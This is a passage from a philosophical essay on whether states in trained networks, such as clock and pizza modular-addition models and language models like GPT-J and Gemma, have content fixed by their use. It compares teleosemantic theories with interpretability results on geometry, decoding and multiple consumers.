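The embeddings are the opposite case, because the two networks use them differently but need the same operand to succeed. We would need a finer notion of content to say that the embeddings still differ in content. Gottlob Frege offered one. The names "the morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but someone who doesn't know this can believe that the morning star is a planet and deny that the evening star is. Frege concluded that the names differ in sense, the way each presents the planet. By analogy, E_9 might present the number 9 as a turn of 270 degrees in the clock and as a place on the dial in the pizza.

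The usual test for a difference in sense is whether one thinker could accept a claim under one name and reject it under the other. A clock network and a pizza network are separate systems, so the test doesn't apply to them directly. It might come closer to applying to a hybrid network if a fault put the first operand at 9 on the clock circle and at 10 on the pizza circle. But two clock circles with different frequencies could conflict in the same way, so the conflict requires two vehicles but doesn't require the network to use them differently.

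A simpler reply is that what numbers mean doesn't depend on the method used to calculate with them. One shopkeeper may add two prices in her head while another uses an abacus, but the price tags mean the same to both. If every difference in processing changed the content, two pizza networks with differently wired MLPs would also have embeddings with different contents, even though both average the embeddings and double the angle.

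This reply works for the embeddings but not for the midpoint with two readings. Finding a sum and finding a halfway time are different tasks, and the midpoint must meet different conditions to be correct for each. A difference in use therefore seems to change the content only when it changes what would make the state correct.

### Where the views disagree

The table shows what each view implies about three comparisons. The second column compares E_9 in a clock and a pizza, and the third compares a combined vector at 60 degrees in each. The last column compares the midpoint of 1 and 3 in the two networks that average and differ only in their later layers. Egan has two rows because she separates mathematical content from the gloss.

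| View | E_9 | Combined vector at 60° | Midpoint with two readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Same: an operand of 9 | Different: a sum of 2 or of 4 | Different: a sum of 4 or a halfway time of 2 |
| Shea | Same: an operand of 9 | Different: a sum of 2 or of 4 | Different: a sum of 4 or a halfway time of 2 |
| Cummins | Same: whatever the circle mirrors | Different: a point on a circle or in a disc | Same: a point in a disc |
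| Neander | Same: the token 9 | Different: a sum of 2 or a pair of numbers | Same: the pair 1 and 3 |
| Egan, mathematical content | Same: one complex number | Different: a product or a mean | Same: a mean |
| Egan, gloss | Same: an operand of 9 | Different: a sum of 2 or of 4 | Different: a sum of 4 or a halfway time of 2 |

All the views agree on the first two comparisons, though for different reasons, so we can't choose between the views using the clock and the pizza alone. The views disagree when the midpoint keeps its origin and only its use changes. The verdict on E_9 would change under the finer versions of Millikan's and Shea's views, on which E_9 directs a particular operation or mirrors a more specific relation.

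### Shared geometry without shared use

Researchers often compare networks by the geometry of their internal states. Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, measures how closely the similarities between inputs in one network match those in another, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a circle, the similarity of two numbers is the dot product of their embeddings, cos w(a − b). An ideal clock and an ideal pizza with one circle of the same frequency therefore score 1, even though their algorithms differ. Two ideal clocks with one circle each use the same algorithm but score 0 if their frequencies differ, because waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated.

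Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, warn against inferring content from this kind of measure. They criticize the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, in which Huh and colleagues (2024) propose that large models develop similar internal geometry because they all approximate a single underlying reality. Landau and Keren reply that similar geometry doesn't explain why a state has one content rather than another, and that content depends partly on the processes that use the state. They also cite Gröger and colleagues, who found that larger models produce more chance matches and that many of the reported similarities disappeared after correcting for this.

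Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove that geometry and function can vary independently in networks with two linear layers. Such a network multiplies its input by a matrix W₁ to get a hidden state, then multiplies that state by W₂ to get its output. For any invertible matrix Q,

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁,

so we can transform every hidden state by Q and undo the change in the next layer. In one example, Braun and colleagues arranged the hidden states of a network in the shape of an elephant without changing its outputs. The reverse is also possible, since a new W₂ gives the same hidden states a different function.

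However, Braun and colleagues found that in some of these networks, such as those that solve the task with the smallest possible weights, the training data completely determine the similarities among hidden states. Two networks can therefore share a geometry because that geometry keeps their weights small. This fits the explanation in *Beyond Neural Collapse* of why circles form under weight decay.

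*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) concludes that similar representations are sufficient for functional similarity. This seems to contradict this independence, but the two papers appear to use "functional" differently. *Bridging* is about the information that a newly trained reader could use, while Braun and colleagues study what a network's own output layer computes. Two identical circles give any new reader the same information, whatever the existing layers do with it.

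### Decodable information and used information

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they train a decoder, a program that works out from brain activity what someone is seeing. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, reject the assumption that successful decoding is strong evidence of what the activity represents. A decoder can exploit any difference between two patterns, even one the brain ignores. In one study they cite, a decoder was right 86 percent of the time with activity from V1, an early visual area, but only 65 percent with activity from V5/MT+, even though that area specialises in motion.

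Failure to decode information is also weak evidence that it is absent. Ritchie and colleagues describe a study of macaques in which decoders could not identify faces from brain scans of certain areas, although single-cell recordings showed that those areas strongly represent identity.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend changing the information inside a network to find out whether later computations use it. They also distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does. The two tests on E_1 illustrate this distinction. Turning E_1 shows that its angle matters in both networks, but not which network uses the clock algorithm and which uses the pizza, because their answers change in the same way. Stretching E_1 can show this, because the two algorithms would then give different answers.

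Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, looked for a gap between geometry and use in 16 language models that answered 800 reasoning problems. They divided each model's layers at the point where a decoder could first predict better than chance whether the answer would be right. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that the models encode problems in similar ways but produce their answers differently.

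The result suggests that different computations can use similar states, but other figures in the paper weaken this evidence. Untrained models had a CKA of 0.864 with one another, so much of the early similarity may come from their shared architecture. The paper also reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 0.274.

Usama and Chang then tested whether the models use the information about correctness. A decoder trained on one model predicted whether another model's answers were correct with 66 percent accuracy, compared with 62.9 percent for always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the directions the decoder relied on, only 1.5 percent of answers changed, or 5.5 percent on a larger set of problems. They infer that the models hardly use this information. But the decoder barely beat guessing, so removing those directions may have removed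 little information.

Information that has little effect on the immediate output can also be used later. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, studied how the text-and-image model Gemma4-12B-it writes the answers to sums. They found 13 directions in its internal states that carried the whole answer, but replacing the number there produced the complete new answer in at most 6.4 percent of cases. They then set these 13 directions to match one answer, such as 57, and the other directions to match another with the same first digit, such as 52. In 77.6 percent of these cases, the model's top choice for the second digit came from the answer in the 13 directions (7 in this example), so the model had used that information one digit later.

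Usama and Chang also found that, in mathematics, the models' states were more alike on problems that most of them solved (a CKA of 0.89) than on those that most failed (0.76). Across all subjects together, the pattern reversed. They suggest that models that succeed at arithmetic must work in similar ways because it allows few correct algorithms, but they say this explanation needs independent testing. The clock and pizza algorithms are a reason for caution, because they are two methods for doing the same very simple arithmetic.

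### Moving embeddings from one network to the other

An experimenter could test the two uses more directly by replacing one network's embeddings with the other's, leaving the later layers unchanged, and checking whether the network still adds correctly. When Zhong and colleagues isolated circles, they changed the embeddings within a single network, so its later layers still received points from their own circle.

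The two circles would first have to match in frequency. On the dial with k = 5, the points at 30 and 90 degrees belong to 5 and 3. If we moved the embeddings of 1 and 3 from an ordinary clock face into a network trained on that dial, the network would treat them as 5 and 3 and answer 8. We would also have to align the circles' planes and match their sizes.

With ideal algorithms and perfect circles, the transplant would work in both directions. This would support the view that both networks need the same operand, but it wouldn't refute someone who thinks the embeddings differ in sense, because that person already accepts that the vectors match and thinks the difference lies in how each network uses them.

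Trained circles are less regular, so the transplant might work better in one direction. A clock tolerates embeddings of unequal length, so training is less likely to equalise them. The clock's uneven embeddings could cause the same kind of error in a pizza as the doubled E_1, but the pizza's more even embeddings should work in a clock. *Bridging* reports that this kind of asymmetry is common in stitching, which connects part of one network to part of another through a trained adapter, and recommends testing both directions.

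*Bridging* also finds that states can look different under a rigid transformation but identical under a more flexible one. An adapter that could rescale each point separately would even out the lengths and hide the difference between the networks. The transplant should therefore allow only rotations, reflections and a single rescaling applied to all points.

MLP-Add and MLP-Concat would again make a better pair than Models A and B. The relative length of the embeddings affects the direction of the sum that MLP-Add computes, but not the direction of the product that an idealised MLP-Concat keeps.

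Juan and colleagues ran a related experiment within one model, using the directions that control its answers to sums in text and in images. Using the text directions on images, or the reverse, recovered on average 53.2 percent of the full effect for the same operation. When they carried changes in the number across with a fitted rotation, the figure rose to about 72 percent, and adding a single change of scale raised it to 91.4 percent. The scale from text to images was about 0.65 for both addition and subtraction. Length here resembles length in the pizza, since the later layers work best with the right scale, but that scale depends on the form of the input and not on the particular number. However, the same later layers received the numbers from text and from images, whereas a transplant between a clock and a pizza would change the receiving layers.

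## Which part of a network counts as the consumer, and what follows when there are several

So far, we have treated everything after the embedding layer as the consumer of E_a. A smaller part of the network might count instead, and on Millikan's theory a different consumer can give a state a different content. One state may also have several consumers. Such a state would be a better test case than the clock and pizza algorithms, because all the uses would occur in one network and nobody could object that they involve different vehicles.

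### Candidates for the consumer of E_9

The table shows four parts of an ideal pizza network that might be the consumer of E_9 when the network adds 9 and 7 on the clock face.

| Part | What it receives | What its success requires | What E_9 represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, if its job is only to average | E_9 and E_7 | Any two vectors | Nothing |
| First MLP layer | The midpoint of 9 and 7 | A sum of 4 | Nothing by itself |
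| Output layer | The outputs of the MLP's units | A sum of 4 | Nothing by itself |
| Everything after the embedding layer | E_9 and E_7 | A first operand of 9, if the second is 7 | An operand of 9 |

The MLP and the output layer receive only vectors that earlier layers have computed from E_9, not E_9 itself. They succeed only if the sum is 4, which 8 + 8 would also give, so they look like consumers of the midpoint rather than of E_9. This depends on the network's wiring, because MLP-Concat has no attention, so its first MLP layer receives both embeddings and could be a consumer of each.

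Choosing a smaller consumer can also make the content vaguer. On the circle with k = 14 in the network of Nanda and colleagues, the points for 9 and 17 are only about 3 degrees apart, so the units that serve this circle produce almost the same scores for either operand. If those units are the consumer, the point for 9 represents at most that the operand is 9, 17 or another number near them on that circle. If the consumer is a single unit, the content is vaguer still, because a unit in a pizza is active for half of all midpoint directions, and that half includes midpoints for every answer. The operand has to be exactly 9 only when the consumer is the whole network.

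### Whether anything picks out one consumer

Millikan requires a consumer to have a proper function, but this doesn't narrow the choice much, because training shaped the weights of every layer. The layers' functions are also nested, just as a heart supplies the muscles with oxygen by pumping blood. In a pizza network, attention averages two vectors. This puts the midpoint on the right line, which helps the network give the right sum. If we describe attention's function by this last effect, attention needs the operand to be 9, just as the whole network does. Choosing a consumer is therefore partly the same problem as choosing how finely to describe its function.

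One reason to count the whole remaining network as the consumer is the way these networks learn. Training compares the logits with the right answer and has no separate target for attention or the MLP, so an intermediate layer can do well or badly only through its effect on the logits.

However, always treating everything downstream as the consumer hides the steps of the computation, because the midpoint of 1 and 3, the vector after doubling and the final scores would then all represent a sum of 4. Shea raises this kind of problem with ALCOVE, a network that learns to sort objects into two boxes. Each unit in its middle layer responds to one familiar object, and each output unit responds to a category. If the middle layer confuses two objects from the same category, the object still goes into the right box, so correct sorting doesn't show whether a middle unit represents an object or its category.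 Shea chooses the object, because going from visual features to object to category explains how the network sorts, while representing the category twice would leave out a step.

Shea reaches this result without identifying a consumer, by asking how all the parts together achieve the task. For E_9, his method gives an operand of 9, the same answer as treating the whole remaining network as the consumer. The answers might differ for the midpoint, because by the reasoning about ALCOVE, the midpoint of 1 and 3 could represent that pair, and only the vector after doubling would represent their sum. His account therefore gives weaker support than Millikan's to the verdict that the midpoint represents 4.

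### One circle read twice

Signals with two consumers are common in biology. In an example Shea takes from Stegmann, a chicken sees a predator and makes a call that warns other chickens. The call also shows the predator that the chicken has seen it and could easily escape. The other chickens and the predator both benefit, but they act on different facts.

Shea also describes a case inside one animal, the worm *C. elegans*. Pressure on its front end sets off a reflex that steadies it. This reflex would interfere when the worm pushes itself forward, so the signal that drives the movement also cancels the reflex. Shea suggests that the signal is both an instruction to move and a report to the steadying mechanism that the worm is about to move. He concludes that two downstream uses can give one vehicle two contents, although he allows that some animals may send two separate signals.

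The hybrids that Zhong and colleagues suggest for modular addition are not cases of this kind, because they would use some circles in a clock and others in a pizza. Accompanying pizzas also use separate circles. We could count the whole embedding as one vehicle, but the two readers would still respond to different parts of it.

The units that carry both first- and second-order terms are a better candidate. Ordinary attention uses an embedding twice, once to help set the weights and once as a vector to be weighted. Suppose the weight on the first number is ½ + s and the weight on the second is ½ − s. The output of attention is then

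(½ + s)E_a + (½ − s)E_b = (E_a + E_b)/2 + s(E_a − E_b).

The first part is the pizza's midpoint. In the attention heads that Nanda and colleagues described, the second part contains the products of coordinates that the clock needs. A unit that receives both parts gets first-order terms from the first and second-order terms from the second.

For example, let s be 0.1 times the difference between the first coordinates of E_a and E_b. On the clock face, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, so the first part is zero for both. The second part is (0.3, 0.17) for 1 + 7 and (0.1, 0.17) for 2 + 8, so later layers can distinguish the two pairs.

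If the weights and the vectors both depend on the same circle, one circle is read twice, but both readings contribute to the same sum. If a fault replaces E_9 with E_10, the weights and the weighted vectors both change to those for an operand of 10. The two readings therefore need the same operand, so on Millikan's theory E_9 still has one content.

### The number helix

Language models use one set of weights for many tasks, so they are a natural place to look for consumers with different functions. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the state on a number's token fits a generalised helix, which combines four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and a line that rises with the number.

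Researchers tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by changing the first number in a sum, inserting the helix for the original number, and measuring how far the logit of the original answer rose. It rose by 7.21 on average in the best layer, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the full original state.

They then traced which parts of GPT-J read the helices. Of the 20 most important attention heads, 11 copy the helices of the two operands to the last position in the prompt. Four MLPs between layers 14 and 18 mainly read these copies and build a helix for the sum. Seven MLPs between layers 19 and 27 mainly read the new helix and raise the logit of the answer, with help from five more attention heads. About a dozen components therefore read the helix for the sum, but they all contribute to one answer.

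Kantamneni and Tegmark call GPT-J's method the clock algorithm, although they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. A pizza algorithm that averaged the circles and doubled the angle would also produce circles for the sum, so a helix for the sum doesn't by itself show which algorithm GPT-J uses.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" also tests the helix on other tasks, including subtraction and finding a number's remainder after division by 2. In models of this kind, the state on a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin in the same way, the state on 9 is therefore identical whether the prompt continues with "+ 7" or "mod 2". This is one vehicle in the strictest sense, but its two uses depend on different facts about the number, since adding 7 depends on its being 9 and finding the remainder depends only on its being odd.

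The evidence that GPT-J uses the helix is much weaker for remainders than for addition, since inserting the helix raised the correct answer's logit by only 1.11. On three of the five extra tasks, the helix also did worse than a general summary of the state with the same number of dimensions, so those tasks may depend on other features.

### A character count with several readers

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) give the clearest account of several components reading one state in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens rather than individual characters, so it has to compute how many characters are already on the current line.

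The researchers averaged the model's early states for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie along a twisting curve. Six dimensions capture 95 percent of the variance among them. Replacing one count's average with another's within these six dimensions was enough to change where the model broke the line. Removing the six dimensions strongly affected the model's predictions only where a line break came next.

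Several attention heads in one layer compare this count with the line width, which has a similar curve. Each head in effect rotates one curve to line up with the other at a different distance from the end of the line. One head's output changes most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters are left, a second's when 10 to 20 are left, and a third's when 5 to 15 are left. The first head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters left, but the sum of the three outputs distinguishes them.

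Suppose the line width is 50. The first head would then react in much the same way to counts of 45 and 33. If it were the only consumer, the state for 45 might represent only that the count is 45 or 33. But later layers use the combined output of the heads to decide whether the next word fits, which requires the right count. It is therefore better to treat the heads as one consumer, for which the state represents a count of 45.

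### A number read one digit at a time

The readers that Juan and colleagues found in Gemma4-12B-it have more distinct functions. At the last position before the answer, in layer 43 of 48, they identified 22 directions that control the result of a sum. The output layer uses nine of these to choose the first digit. The other 13 influence the second digit, and attention reads them at the next step. When the researchers changed only the nine directions, the model wrote the new first digit with 94.7 percent probability, compared with 14.0 percent when they changed only the 13. They did not identify which attention heads read the 13 directions.

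In another test, the nine directions were set to match one number, such as 52, and the 13 to match a number with two different digits, such as 67. In 51.6 percent of cases, the model wrote the first digit of the first number followed by the second digit of the second, which gives 57 in this example. The 13 directions carry information about the whole number 67, but the later reader used mainly the second digit. If use fixes content, these directions represent that the second digit is 7, though they could represent 67 if structure is enough.

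The nine directions are at right angles to the 13, so this is still not quite one vehicle with two consumers. The two sets could count as two vehicles within one vector, like the two kinds of circle in a hybrid. The comparison of text with images differs again, because it involves several producers rather than several consumers.

### What a state with two readers represents

None of these cases quite fits, so we can combine the two networks that use the same midpoint differently. The combined network would average two hours and pass the midpoint to two output layers, one that gives the sum and one that gives the halfway time. As before, reversing the midpoint of 1 and 3 would leave the sum at 4 but change the halfway time from 2 to 8.

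We could give the midpoint a single disjunctive content, "the sum is 4 or the halfway time is 2", which favours neither reader, but then we could not explain the second layer's mistake as a misrepresentation. The sum is 4 whenever the halfway time is 2, so the disjunction is equivalent to "the sum is 4", and the reversed midpoint would be correct.

Another option is that the midpoint represents nothing until a consumer reads it. In favour of this view, whether reversing the midpoint is an error depends on the consumer. But a consumer may read a state late or not at all. If someone stops Gemma after its first digit, attention never uses the stored information about the second digit, although the model produced that state in the usual way. Millikan's theory avoids this problem by tying content to what consumers have the function of doing, so a bee dance that no bee watches still represents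 nectar.

A common content is more plausible. The midpoint could represent a halfway time of 2 for both layers, and the sum of 4 follows from it. This gives a simple explanation of how one state supports two answers, and it resembles Shea's reason for giving the parietal state one content, number, across different tasks. But the reversed midpoint would be false for both layers, yet the first would still succeed in its normal way. A defender can reply that the first layer uses only part of the content, and that this part is still true. This reply is weaker when neither answer follows from the other. If the second layer gave the distance between the two hours, the common content would have to be "the sum is 4 and the distance is 2", which is two contents joined by "and".

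The remaining option is that the midpoint has a different content for each layer, a sum of 4 for one and a halfway time of 2 for the other. This fits the fault, because the reversed midpoint is true for the first layer and false for the second. The main objection is that contents could multiply without limit, since every attention head and MLP unit is a consumer of some kind.

We can limit the number of consumers by counting two only when one can succeed at its job while the other fails. The two output layers pass this test. The readers of Gemma's two digits also pass, because training scores a language model on each token separately. The heads that Gurnee and colleagues studied do not pass, because they contribute to a single decision about the line break. The two readings of a circle inside attention do not pass either, because they contribute to a single sum.
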